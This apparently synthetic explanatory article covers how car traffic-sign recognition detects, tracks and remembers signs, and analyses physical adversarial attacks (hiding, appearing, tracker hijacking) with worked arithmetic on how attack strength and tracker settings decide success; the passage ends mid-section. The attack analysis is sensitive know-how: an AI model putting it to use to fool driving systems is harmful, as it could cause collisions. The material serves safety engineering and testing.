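# How cars remember traffic signs: effects on safety and on adversarial attacks

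## How a car detects and remembers a traffic sign

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is a driver-assistance function that uses a camera to find and identify road signs, then shows them to the driver or passes them to driving software. The camera usually sits behind the windscreen near the rear-view mirror, and the recognized sign appears in the instrument cluster, on the central screen or in a head-up display (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence of TSR on the websites or in the manuals of at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

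A car's camera records separate frames, and a sign appears in them for a few seconds at most. To respond to the sign after it has left view, or during a frame in which the software missed it, the car relies on stored information, which is its memory of the sign.

### One sign, from camera to brakes

Take a car that approaches a STOP sign at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with a camera that records 20 frames a second and software that can first detect the sign at 50 m. The car moves 0.67 m between frames and reaches the sign after 3.7 seconds and 75 frames. It cannot use all of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, put the point at which the sign or its stop line drops out of the picture at about 4 m, though this varies with the length of the bonnet and the position of the camera. They also used two braking rates, 3.4 m/s² for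 a comfortable stop and 6 m/s² for a hard one. For a stop line level with the sign, and with no allowance for delays in the computer or the brakes, the approach looks like this:

| Distance to sign | Time since 50 m | Frames since 50 m | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0 s | 0 | The sign becomes detectable |
| 26 m | 1.8 s | 35 | Last chance to begin a comfortable stop |
| 15 m | 2.6 s | 52 | Last chance to begin a hard stop |
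| 4 m | 3.4 s | 69 | The sign leaves the picture |
| 0 m | 3.7 s | 75 | The car passes the sign |

So the software has between 35 and 52 frames in which to find the sign, make sure of it and decide to brake.

The first step is the detector, a neural network that processes one frame and outputs detections, each with a box around a supposed sign, a class such as "STOP", and a confidence score. Distant signs are hard to detect because they cover few pixels. In Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, which describes a system from the chip maker Qualcomm, a sign 200 m away covers only about 10 × 10 pixels. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the same sign would be about 40 pixels across at 50 m and 80 at 25 m. More than half of the 69 usable frames in the example come from the far half of the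 approach, where the sign is small.

The 50 m in the example depends on the detector as much as on the road. Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed an ordinary STOP sign from 45 m down to 4 m and ran several well-known detectors on the video. Faster R-CNN, a slower and more accurate design, found the sign in every frame. YOLO v3, a faster one, found it in every frame only within 20 m, in 80% of frames between 20 and 25 m, and in 12% between 25 and 30 m. A car using YOLO v3 would have about 15 frames of fairly reliable detection before it had to start braking hard. Both detectors are now old, and Qualcomm's system, which adds laser ranging (LiDAR) to the camera, reports signs out to 200 m.

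One detection may be a mistake, so most systems then wait for several that agree. Edge-TSR, which Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) built and tested in *Beyond Benchmarks*, runs its detector on every third frame and passes each detection to a second network that reads the sign. It locks a label once at least three of the last five readings give the same class with enough confidence. At 20 frames a second, the third reading could come 0.3 seconds after the first, with the sign still 46 m away.

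To count agreeing detections, the software uses a tracker to determine which ones belong to the same sign. The tracker predicts where a sign's box will be in the next frame, matches the prediction to a new detection, and keeps the result in a record called a track. As the car approaches a sign, the box moves outwards in the image and grows, both at an increasing rate. Lazar and colleagues therefore run two motion models in parallel, one that assumes constant acceleration across the image and one that lets the acceleration change. The tracker creates a track after H consecutive frames with a detection (the hit count) and deletes it after R consecutive frames without one (the reserved age).

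The car may then filter the detected signs further. The Qualcomm system estimates how much of the sign is hidden, whether it is readable, whether it is part of a larger panel, and whether it applies to the car's own lane. It treats signs more than 100 m away as irrelevant for the moment. Information about the remaining signs goes to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, and from there to the controls. In a simpler car, it goes only to the dashboard.

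European rules on intelligent speed assistance cover both kinds of output. A text from the Council of the European Union requires these systems to inform the driver of the speed limit and to either warn the driver or control the speed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the test procedures.

### Why the newest frame is not enough

Detectors miss signs that are in plain view. Mishra and colleagues list several causes, including motion blur, distortion from cameras that expose a picture row by row, passing obstructions, oncoming headlights and instability in the detector itself. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations*, a page for owners, adds low sun, spray from the vehicle ahead, tunnel exits and rough roads. On a set of deliberately difficult driving scenes, Lazar and colleagues' detector found 73% of the signs in each frame. At that rate, the example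 car would miss its STOP sign in about 19 of 69 frames, and a display that showed only the newest frame's result would flicker. In practice, misses cluster at long range or during a burst of glare, which is worse than evenly spread misses because the gaps last longer.

How much memory helps depends on how it works. Mishra and colleagues tested Edge-TSR on a night-time recording of dense traffic, where it labelled 64.75% of sign appearances correctly without memory and 75.33% with it. Neither half of the mechanism helped much alone. Voting over recent readings without locking the winner gave 65.17%. Locking on confidence without a vote gave 62.64%, which is worse than no memory, because the system locked in early mistakes. Lazar and colleagues' tracker raised the share of signs found only from 73% to 74%, but it raised the share of detections that were real signs from 66% to 71%. Two standard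 trackers reduced the share of signs found, to 68% and 69%. These results suggest that a tracker helps mainly by removing brief false detections, and much less by filling gaps.

A camera-based detector cannot find a sign behind a lorry, however much it is improved, so the car has to act on what it detected earlier. If a lorry blocks the view for one second, the example car loses sight of the sign for 20 frames and travels 13.4 m. A sign that disappears at 28 m reappears at about 15 m, when the car can stop only by braking hard. In a queue of traffic, the blockage can last a minute, far longer than any gap that blur would cause.

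The sign is out of the picture for the last 4 m before the line. A car travelling at a steady 30 mph covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, or six frames. A car braking hard to obey the sign takes about 1.2 seconds, and then stands at the line, still with no sign in the picture, for as long as the driver waits. A memory tuned to the steady-speed case could therefore expire while the car is stopping or waiting at the line.

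Cars would need to remember speed limits even if detection were perfect, because a new limit applies from the sign onwards. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four production cars, three of which could read speed limits. All three displayed the new limit only once the car's body was halfway past the sign. The delay makes sense, because a driver who saw a higher limit early might speed up too soon. By then the sign is out of the camera's view, so the car must be displaying a stored limit. It must then keep that limit in force until another replaces it, perhaps several kilometres later. One of the cars did the opposite with STOP signs, displaying the sign when it was detected and removing it once the car had passed.

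A faster car captures fewer frames of each sign. At 60 mph the example car has half as many. Lazar and colleagues report that their full system missed 0.32% of signs in towns and 1.16% on highways, and they attribute part of the difference to slower driving in towns, which gives the tracker more frames per sign. Town scenes also contain more signs, so a single miss raises the percentage less. In a road trial of Edge-TSR, the car travelled about 4 m between detector runs at its top speed of 71 km/h, and a few briefly visible signs passed out of view before the system could lock a label.

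### Where memory can sit

The simplest place for a car to remember a sign is the track. A track holds the sign's last box and class, and can also hold judgements about the sign. For example, once the Qualcomm system decides in any single frame that a sign is part of a larger panel, it copies that decision to the whole track. This memory expires after a set number of frames without a detection, and Wang, Xie and colleagues put the usual maximum at about three seconds. A car travels 40 m in that time at 30 mph, but may not move at all in a queue.

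In location memory, the system stores a sign with its position, tracks the car's movement, and deletes the record once the car has passed that position, however long that takes. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this "spatial memorization". They inferred it from three of the four cars they tested, which still acted on a sign 60 seconds after the researchers hid it.

With learned memory, a neural network carries internal features from earlier frames into its processing of the current one, so a sign that was clear a moment ago can still influence the output when it is blurred. This memory has no list of signs, so an engineer cannot delete the STOP sign from it. Mishra and colleagues avoided methods of this kind, such as recurrent feature aggregation, because of the computation they require on small in-car hardware.

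A stored map is a form of memory that others prepare before the journey. The European rules let a speed assistance system use electronic map data as well as the signs it observes. A map can include limits that no camera can read. Highways News, in *HERE launches Intelligent Speed Assistance map for carmakers*, gives the example of national default limits that have no roadside sign. However, a map may be out of date and lack new signs. A map can also confuse tests of the other kinds of memory, because the car may get a sign from the map. Wang, Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by placing their signs temporarily on the roof of a car park, so no map could have included them.

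### Attacks, and what counts as success

An adversarial attack on traffic sign recognition (TSR) places a pattern in the camera's view that causes the neural network to make an error. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) distinguished two types of attack, a distinction later researchers kept. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign, usually with stickers or a printed cover on the sign. An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign that is not there, and it needs no access to a real sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that the pattern could be on a billboard or the back of a vehicle, and that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision.

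A misclassification attack makes the system read one real sign as another. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) divides these attacks into those meant to cause any wrong reading and those meant to cause a particular one, such as a higher speed limit.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the target network and tune the pattern against it. Carmakers do not publish their networks, so an attacker who wants to fool a production car will normally use a transfer attack. The attacker builds the pattern on a surrogate, a similar network they can inspect, and hopes it also works on the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this a black-box attack, while *The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses "gray-box" for patterns carried over from a white-box setting to other models.

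Researchers have mostly measured attacks by their frame-level success rate, the share of camera frames in which the attack has its intended effect on the detector. What matters to a driver is the system-level success rate, the share of approaches to a sign in which the final display or driving behaviour is wrong. The two rates can be very different. Wang, Luo and colleagues reproduced hiding attacks that removed a STOP sign from many frames, but none made their simulated car run the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues judge success at the moment the driver needs the information, which is before the car passes a STOP sign and as it passes a speed limit sign.

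Memory explains much of the gap, because one remembered detection can determine whether the car stops. Suppose a hiding attack works on the example car throughout the approach except for one second, between 40 m and 27 m. The attack succeeds in 49 of 69 frames, or 71%. But the other 20 frames are more than enough to confirm the sign, and a car with location memory then remembers it, brakes and stops, so the attack fails at system level. Now suppose an appearing attack produces a false STOP sign in only those 20 frames. Its frame-level success rate is just 29%, but the car remembers the false sign and stops even though there is no real sign.

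A car must confirm a detection before it stores the sign, and a single stray frame is normally not enough. The stored sign must then last until the car needs it, which a short-lived track may not. A car that first confirms a real STOP sign at 10 m will show it on the dashboard but still overrun the line, so a hiding attack that causes this delay fails if the goal is to keep the sign off the dashboard and succeeds if the goal is to make the car miss the line. Making signs easier to store helps resist hiding attacks, but it also makes false signs easier to store. The central question is how much evidence a car should require before it stores a sign, and how much before it deletes one.

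## Setting how long a tracker keeps an unseen sign

Tracking-by-detection links each frame's detections into tracks. Researchers developed it to follow people and vehicles, and nearly all the published settings and attacks concern those. Unlike them, a sign stands still, so all its movement in the picture comes from the car's own motion.

### What the tracker does in each frame

*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) reduced the method to a few steps that most later trackers keep. Its tracker, SORT, uses only the position and size of an object's box, not its appearance.

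Each SORT track holds seven numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, its area, its ratio of width to height, and the rates at which the first three are changing. When a new frame arrives, SORT predicts the box's position using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements. SORT's filter assumes that the box crosses the picture at a constant speed.

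The tracker then compares every predicted box with every new detection using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two 40-by-40-pixel boxes offset horizontally by 10 pixels share 1,200 square pixels and cover 2,000, so their IoU is 0.6.

One detection may overlap two tracks, for instance where two signs share a post. Suppose detection A overlaps track 1 by 0.6 and track 2 by 0.5, while detection B overlaps track 1 by 0.5 and track 2 not at all. Taking the best pair first would match A to track 1 and leave B unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total overlap, which here is A with track 2 and B with track 1. SORT then rejects any pair whose overlap is below a set minimum. A lorry that passes in front of a sign will rarely take over the sign's track, because its box is so much larger than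 the sign's that the overlap is small.

After matching, the filter corrects each track that has a detection:

new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

In the simplest case, K = P / (P + N), where P is the variance of the prediction and N is the variance the engineer expects in the detector's measurements. If P and N are equal, the track moves halfway from its prediction to the detection. The filter corrects the speed in the same way, so a box detected further to the right than predicted also makes the track move faster to the right. In each frame without a detection, the track keeps its uncorrected prediction and P grows.

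A detection that matches no track starts a new one, with a speed of zero and a large uncertainty about that speed. The new track stays on probation until it reaches the hit count H. In the version of SORT described in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), each frame without a match adds one to a track's count of lost frames, and any match resets the count to zero. The tracker deletes the track when the count reaches the reserved age R. The reset matters to an attacker because, with R = 60, a single detection after 59 misses means the tracker won't delete the track until it misses 60 more frames in a row.

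### Published settings

Bewley and colleagues set the limit to one missed frame. They only wanted to link each frame to the next, and they thought that assuming constant speed would predict real movement poorly over longer gaps.

This prediction is very poor for a roadside sign. The sign's distance from the centre of the picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the car, so its speed across the picture rises with the inverse square of that distance. Between 50 m and 15 m, it becomes 11 times as fast. In the earlier example, a lorry blocks the view for one second while the car travels from 28 m to about 15 m from the sign. If the sign is 0.75 m wide, stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path and is 40 pixels across at 50 m, its box is 286 pixels from the centre when it disappears and is moving outwards at about 7 pixels a frame. Twenty frames later, the tracker predicts that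 the box will be at 423 pixels, but the sign reappears at 548 pixels and the two boxes do not touch.

A tracker with a long reserved age would still hold a STOP sign at that moment, as the planner needs, but it would treat the reappearing sign as a new object and start a second track. Adding a constant acceleration moves the prediction to 488 pixels, which is enough for some overlap. This is a good reason to use accelerating motion models for signs, as Lazar and colleagues do.

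The longest common setting comes from *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (2019), in which Ji Zhu and colleagues set H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to 2 times the frame rate. They chose these and the tracker's other thresholds based on accuracy on the training videos of MOT16, a benchmark for tracking people. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), Jia, Lu and colleagues applied the same rule to driving, where it gives H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames a second. (A different Jia and colleagues wrote *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*.) They said that real driving systems usually use smaller values.

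In the 2023 study that introduced SysAdv, their method for strengthening hiding attacks, Wang, Luo and colleagues list three (H, R) pairs: (4, 6) for Baidu's driving system Apollo, (3, 5) for the open-source system Autoware.AI, and (4, 40) for Zhu and colleagues' tracker. The last pair is what the rule gives at 20 frames a second. Autoware has since moved to a limit in seconds. Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker* documentation gives a default lifetime of 1.0 second, and an earlier version, *multi object tracker*, also lists a minimum of three measurements before a track of unknown class counts as confident.

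| Setting | H | R | Time without a detection, at 20 frames a second | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | varies | 1 | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Autoware.AI, as listed in 2023 | 3 | 5 | 0.25 s | 3.4 m |
| Apollo, as listed in 2023 | 4 | 6 | 0.3 s | 4 m |
| Autoware, current default | – | set in seconds | 1.0 s | 13.4 m |
| 0.2 and 2 times the frame rate | 4 | 40 | 2.0 s | 26.8 m |

These settings differ enough to change what the example car does. When the lorry blocks its view for a second, the two short settings from 2023 drop the sign after a quarter of a second or a little more, Autoware's setting drops it just as the sign reappears, and the two-second setting keeps it. Even two seconds is short at the stop line, because hard braking over the last 4 m takes 1.2 of those seconds and the track would expire about 0.8 seconds after the car stops.

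None of these numbers was chosen for signs. Autoware's tracker has models for cars, trucks, buses, trailers, pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects, but no class for signs. An engineer who copies its lifetime into a sign tracker is therefore using a value meant for objects that may move. By contrast, the sample settings in Intel's *How to Configure the Tracker*, for a system of fixed cameras outside the car industry, allow 0.8 seconds without a measurement for moving objects and 1.6 seconds for static ones.

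The duration of a limit set in frames also depends on the hardware. R = 6 lasts 0.3 seconds at 20 frames a second and 0.2 seconds at 30. If the detector runs on only every third frame, as in Edge-TSR, and the tracker counts detector runs, R = 6 lasts 0.9 seconds at 20 frames a second. A tester who reads R from a configuration file therefore also needs the update rate.

Simple counting of this kind is still the usual approach, according to Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues in *Analyzing Track Management Strategies for Multi Object Tracking in Cooperative Autonomous Driving*. The detections or misses counted need not be consecutive. MathWorks' *Multi-Object Tracker*, part of a widely sold toolbox for designing driver assistance, confirms a track after M detections in its first N updates, for example 3 in 5, and deletes it after a set number of misses within a recent window. It can also accept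 a list of the tracks that the sensor should currently be able to detect, and misses on any other track do not count towards deletion. Misses would therefore not count against a sign that is behind a lorry, or one that has left the picture at the stop line, provided that other software correctly works out that the sign is out of view.

### How many misses it takes to lose a sign

Suppose the detector misses the sign in each frame with probability q, independently of the other frames, and the tracker deletes a track after R misses in a row. Let E(R) be the average number of frames until that happens, starting just after a detection. The tracker must first reach R − 1 misses in a row, which takes E(R − 1) frames on average, and then process one more frame. With probability q that frame is also a miss and the track is gone. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. Hence

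E(R) = E(R − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) × E(R)

and, since E(0) = 0,

E(R) = (q^(−R) − 1) / (1 − q).

| Share of frames missed | R = 5 | R = 6 | R = 40 | R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16 | 25 | 5.2 million | 6.6 billion |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 670 | 5,600 |
| 95% | 6 | 7 | 140 | 410 |
| 98% | 5 | 6 | 62 | 118 |

An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames would remove it from a tracker with R = 6 in about 9 frames, which is less than half a second at 20 frames a second. With R = 60 at 30 frames a second, the attack would need about 5,600 frames, or three minutes. A car passes a sign in a few seconds, so the choice of R largely determines whether an attack of that strength succeeds.

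Jia and colleagues argued that an attack needs a success rate of over 98%, because one that fools the detector in 59 frames out of 60 (98.3%) still leaves one detection, which is enough to keep the track. They also argued that no attack published at the time came close to that rate. Later work, including the two attack studies by Ma and colleagues and by Wang, Man and colleagues described below, repeated the figure as if it held for tracking in general.

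The 98% threshold holds for R = 60 and a strict count of consecutive misses. For R = 6, the same arithmetic gives 5 frames in 6, or 83%. A tracker that deletes a sign after 50 misses in the last 60 frames would also have a threshold of about 83%, because stray detections would no longer reset the count to zero. Even for R = 60, 98% is not a sharp cutoff. If misses are independent, an attack that succeeds in 98.3% of frames has only a 36% chance of hiding the sign throughout a given stretch of 60 frames, and an attack needs a 98.9% success rate to have an even chance. Given more than 60 frames, a somewhat weaker attack can succeed. At 98%, it takes an average of 118 frames to produce 60 consecutive misses, or about four seconds at 30 frames a second.

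The weakest assumption here is that misses are independent. Glare, a passing vehicle or an awkward viewing angle lasts for many frames, and so does the effect of an adversarial pattern, which depends on how large the sign appears. Suppose a detector again misses the sign in 90% of frames, but in bursts that last 50 frames on average, with five or six detections between them. (With independent misses, the average burst at this rate is 10 frames.) The average wait for 60 misses in a row then drops from about 5,600 frames to 133, and for 40 misses from about 670 to 72. For R = 6 it rises slightly, from 9 to 11, because a burst has to begin first. Bunched misses remove most of the extra protection that a long reserved age seems to offer, so an engineer who calculates R from an average miss rate will overestimate the protection and should use measured gap lengths instead.

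Published attacks do produce bunched misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues printed the pattern from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* on a STOP sign and filmed it at a range of distances. The detector YOLO v5 missed the sign in 41% of frames on average, but it missed 96% of frames between 30 and 35 m, every frame beyond 35 m, and almost none between 5 and 20 m. If the misses had been spread evenly, six in a row would have occurred about once in 355 frames, so practically never in one approach. Part of the bunching comes from the detector's own limited range. It found a sign without the pattern in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, and never beyond 40 m. The team's driving simulation used the measured miss rate for each distance but dropped frames at random within each 5 m band, so it includes the bunching caused by distance but not shorter bursts.

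Those long runs of misses fall at the start of the approach, when the car has no track to delete. At that stage, the hit count helps the attacker. The average wait for H detections in a row is (p^(−H) − 1) / (1 − p) frames, which is the same formula with the detection rate p = 1 − q in place of q. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames from the moment it comes into range, a tracker with H = 3 needs about 1,100 frames on average to start its first track, and one with H = 4 needs about 11,000. The example car has 69 usable frames. So an attack that works steadily from first sight can keep a sign out of the tracker with a success rate far below 98%, whatever the value of R. The 98% requirement applies much better to a car ahead that the tracker already follows than to a sign.

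The attacks that Wang, Luo and colleagues reproduced failed instead because they lost their effect as the car came closer. Once the detector finds the sign in every frame, four detections take 0.2 seconds. In the simulation, the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached the last point at which it could brake.

### How tracking can extend an attack

A tracker keeps a false sign through missed frames just as it keeps a real one. If an appearing attack produces a false STOP sign for H frames and then stops working, the track remains for up to R more frames. At 20 frames a second with (H, R) = (4, 40), an attack that works for 0.2 seconds can keep the false sign in the tracker for another two seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 27 m. With (4, 6), the false sign remains for at most another 0.3 seconds.

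Jia and colleagues found a way to exploit the prediction step as well, which they called tracker hijacking. The attacker puts a pattern on a vehicle. For a few frames, the pattern must suppress the vehicle's true box and create a similarly shaped one slightly to one side, close enough to match the existing track. The tracker accepts the shifted box as a normal detection. The filter then moves the track's position towards the box and, because the box was not where the filter predicted, also gives the track a sideways speed.

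This can work in two frames. In an invented example, a box 100 pixels wide is at rest in the picture, and the tracker requires an IoU of at least 0.3. Its filter moves the position by 80% of the gap between the detected and predicted positions, and adds 50% of that gap to the speed per frame. A false box 30 pixels to the right moves the track 24 pixels and gives it a speed of 15 pixels a frame, so the next predicted position is 39 pixels from the start. If the attack ends here, the true box still overlaps the prediction with an IoU of 0.44, and the tracker recovers. If a second false box appears 30 pixels beyond the prediction, the track moves to 63 pixels with a speed of 30, and the next prediction is 93. The true box then overlaps the prediction with an IoU of 0.04, so the tracker finds no match and lets the old track drift on.

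After the attack ends, the old track keeps its false speed until R frames have passed without a match. The detector finds the real vehicle again, but the vehicle has no confirmed track until it has collected H detections. Under the rule that sets R to 2 times the frame rate and H to 0.2 times, a parked car can appear to move into the road for two seconds, or a car ahead can appear to move out of the way and be missing from its true place for 0.2 seconds.

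To test this, Jia and colleagues sampled 100 clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, filmed at 30 frames a second, and chose 20 by hand. In ten, the attack tried to make a parked car appear to move in, and in the other ten, to make a car ahead appear to move out. They altered the recorded frames digitally and ran YOLO v3 with a standard Kalman tracker. The attack needed two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames it succeeded nearly every time, while erasing the box succeeded at most 25% of the time unless it lasted for the full R frames. One frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on the noise setting N. A smaller R shortened the hijack's effect but did not prevent the hijack, which succeeded with R = 5 as well as with R = 60.

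Success here meant that the true box no longer matched any existing track when the attack stopped. No car braked or crashed in the experiment. The near-100% rate also applies only when the pattern has fooled the detector in all three frames, which turned out to be the hard part. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the method against Apollo's tracker and counted every attempt. The method succeeded in 24.8% of cases on three detectors and 8.3% on a fourth, YOLOX. The patterns tended to erase the box without creating a new one, leave it where it was, or produce several.

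ControlLoc, their own attack, places and trains the pattern differently. It requires full knowledge of the detector but none of the tracker. It succeeded in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average in tests on four detectors, four trackers at their default settings and clips from two datasets. Ma and colleagues then printed patterns 29 inches (74 cm) square, fixed them to the back of a saloon car and filmed it inside and on top of a parking structure. Apollo's detector and tracker lost the car's true position in 77.5% of the videos (85% in bright light and 70% in the darker interior), but never without the pattern. The differences between conditions are uncertain because there were only five videos for each combination of light, direction and goal, but the attack clearly works with a printed pattern.

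They fed the resulting track positions into Apollo in a driving simulator, and 81.3% of runs at 20 and 40 km/h led to a collision or a needless emergency stop. Shifting a parked car's track into the road worked more often (91.3%) than shifting the track of a car ahead out of it (71.3%). This is the best evidence that a hijacked track can change what a car does, though no one has yet tested the attack on a complete car on a road.

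Later attacks require less of the attacker during the attack. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) painted a virtual vehicle with one fixed pattern whose effect changes with the viewing angle. As the victim drives past, the detected position shifts further in each frame, by 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m on average, and the tracker registers the vehicle as cutting in. In recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset that were not used for training, the patterns caused hard braking in 55% or 62% of cases, depending on the planning software. The highest rate, 87.5%, comes from eight scenes with vans on which the researchers had also trained the pattern. Patterns made for one detector barely affected another, shifting the detected position by at most 0.13 m. *PapMOT* (2025) describes a digital or printed patch meant to disrupt detection and matching together.

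*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses movement instead of a pattern. The attacker walks or drives close to a target of the same kind and changes speed, so that the tracker's constant-speed prediction for the attacker lands on the target and the tracker gives the target the attacker's identity. In simulation, this always worked against SORT and worked up to 93% of the time against five newer trackers. Simple manoeuvres by real people succeeded up to 45% of the time. A better detector would not help, because the detector works perfectly throughout the attack.

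### From vehicles to signs

None of these studies hijacked the track of a traffic sign. The tracking steps are the same, so the attack should be possible, but it would usually achieve less. The planner acts on a vehicle's position and speed, so all the harm comes from giving the vehicle a false sideways speed. The planner's response to a STOP sign depends mainly on whether the sign exists and what it means. A hijacked track keeps the class "STOP" for up to R frames while it drifts. Once the real sign is visible again, it gets a new track after H frames. If H is 4 and the camera runs at 20 frames a second, a car at 30 mph travels only 2.7 m in that time, and a driver watching the dashboard might notice nothing.

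The exception is software that uses a sign's position to decide whether the sign applies to the car, as the Qualcomm system does when it assigns signs to lanes. Moving a STOP sign's track towards a side road, or the track of a slip road's speed limit sign towards the main carriageway, could change that decision without changing the sign's class. Whether a few frames of drift are enough depends on how often the software repeats the decision, and nobody has published a test of this.

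A defender can also check whether a tracked sign appears to move, which would not reveal an error for a vehicle because vehicles do move. In the worked example above, each false box was off by 30% of the object's width. For a sign 0.75 m wide, that is 0.23 m a frame, or 4.5 m/s at 20 frames a second, about as fast as a car can briefly move sideways into a lane. A tracker that works in road coordinates and subtracts its own car's movement can set each sign's speed to zero and treat any steady drift as an error. SORT cannot make this check because it works in image coordinates and does not allow for the camera's movement.

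Ju and colleagues' fixed pattern needs no timing and, like a sign, never changes its appearance, but it relies on a change in viewing angle that mostly comes too late in the approach to a sign. With a sign 3 m to the side, the angle grows only from about 3 to 11 degrees between 50 m and 15 m, where the example car must begin to brake hard. It reaches 37 degrees at 4 m, long after the braking decision. The sign's apparent size more than triples between 50 m and 15 m, so a pattern that shifts the box as the sign appears larger would not have this limit, though that would be a different attack from the one they tested.

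For signs, the ordinary counting rules matter more than hijacking. None of the published values of R covers a long wait behind a lorry or at a stop line. Elapsed time is a poor guide to whether a fixed sign still applies, because that depends on whether the car has passed it.

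## Storing a sign by its position, and testing for it

Location memory drops a sign based on distance instead of the number of missed frames. A sign 20 m ahead of a stationary car stays 20 m ahead, so the car can wait for a minute behind a lorry that hides the sign and still have it on record. Carmakers do not publish how their systems do this. The procedure below is the simplest that would produce the behaviour Wang, Xie and colleagues found in three of the four production cars they tested.

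### From a detection to a stored position

The software first has to work out how far away the sign is. If it knows the sign's real width, it can use the width in the picture:

distance = f × W / w

Here W is the real width in metres, w is the width in pixels, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The 0.75 m sign in the earlier example is 40 pixels across at 50 m, so f is about 2,667 and the distance in metres is 2,000 divided by w. A one-pixel error in w shifts the estimate by about 1.25 m at 50 m but by only 0.11 m at 15 m, so the software should keep correcting the stored position until the sign disappears. Assuming the wrong sign width can cause a larger error. If the sign is 0.9 m wide, software that assumes 0.75 m will place it at 42 m when it is 50 m away.

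The car's own movement gives a second estimate, which does not depend on the sign's size. Suppose the sign is u₁ pixels from the centre of the picture, and u₂ pixels from it after the car has driven b metres straight ahead. At the first of those two points, its distance was

distance = b × u₂ / (u₂ − u₁).

The example sign, 3 m to the side, appears 160 pixels from the image centre at 50 m and 200 pixels from it at 40 m. The car has travelled 10 m and the sign has shifted 40 pixels, so the sign's distance at the first sighting was 10 × 200 / 40 = 50 m.

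The software then stores the sign's class with two coordinates: x, the distance ahead of the car, and y, the distance to its left (negative for a sign on the right). Between updates, wheel sensors measure the distance s that the car travels and a gyroscope measures the angle θ that it turns to the left. The new coordinates are

x′ = (x − s) cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −(x − s) sin θ + y cos θ.

On a straight road, the car updates the stored distance to the sign by subtracting the distance driven. Errors build up only while the car is moving. If the wheel sensors are off by 1%, the stored position drifts by about 0.3 m over 28 m, whether the car takes two seconds or ten minutes to cover that distance.

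Suppose the example car is in slow traffic when it stores a STOP sign 40 m ahead. A lorry hides the sign when the car is 28 m from it, and the queue stops the car at 20 m. For the next minute the wheels do not turn, and x stays at 20 m.

The stored position also helps when the sign comes back into view. In the earlier example, a tracker based on constant speed across the picture predicted that the sign would be 423 pixels from the centre, but it reappeared at 548. Location memory predicts 548 if the stored distance is correct. Even if that distance was 5% too short when the lorry arrived, the prediction is 576, only 28 pixels off for a box 137 pixels wide. The predicted and actual boxes overlap well, so the software can match the sign to its existing record instead of starting a second one.

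Finally, the software has to decide when the car has passed the sign, and an error of a metre or two matters. If the camera sits 2 m behind the front bumper and the stop line is level with the sign, the camera of a car waiting at the line is 2 m short of the sign. If the stored distance is 2 m too short, the software would clear the STOP sign while the car is still waiting. Clearing the sign only when the middle or rear of the car is level with it leaves more room for error.

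The software also needs a limit on y, or a rule that deletes stored signs when the car changes road. Suppose a car turns sharply right 20 m before a speed limit sign that stands 3 m to the car's right. After the turn, the formulas put the sign 3 m ahead and 20 m to the left. Software that checked only the distance ahead would count the sign as passed 3 m later and display the limit of a road the car has left.

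### Stop signs and speed limits need different endings

A STOP sign matters until the car passes it, whereas a speed limit applies from its sign onward. The cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested therefore stopped displaying a STOP symbol when they passed the STOP sign, but started displaying a speed limit when they passed the speed limit sign.

A speed limit therefore needs two records. The first holds the upcoming sign and its position, and the system clears it when the car passes the sign, as it does for a STOP sign. The second holds the limit now in force, which has no position ahead of the car, so the system needs another rule for clearing it. Location memory in the strict sense covers only the first record.

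According to the CX-30 manual page *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, Mazda's STOP symbol appears when the camera recognizes a sign that applies to the car, at speeds up to about 40 km/h, and disappears a set time later. The Mazda3 sold in the United States also uses a timer, but shows the symbol at speeds up to about 65 km/h. In both cars, a speed limit recognized by the camera appears only once the car has passed the sign. Because the same car can handle the two kinds of sign differently, a tester cannot assume that a result for speed limits also holds for STOP signs.

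The dashboard symbol also may not match what the software has stored for braking. The software could remove a STOP sign from the dashboard after a few seconds but keep it stored for braking, or keep displaying the sign after dropping it for braking. This hardly matters in a car that only informs the driver, but in a car that brakes for signs, a tester has to observe the braking too.

### What ends a displayed limit

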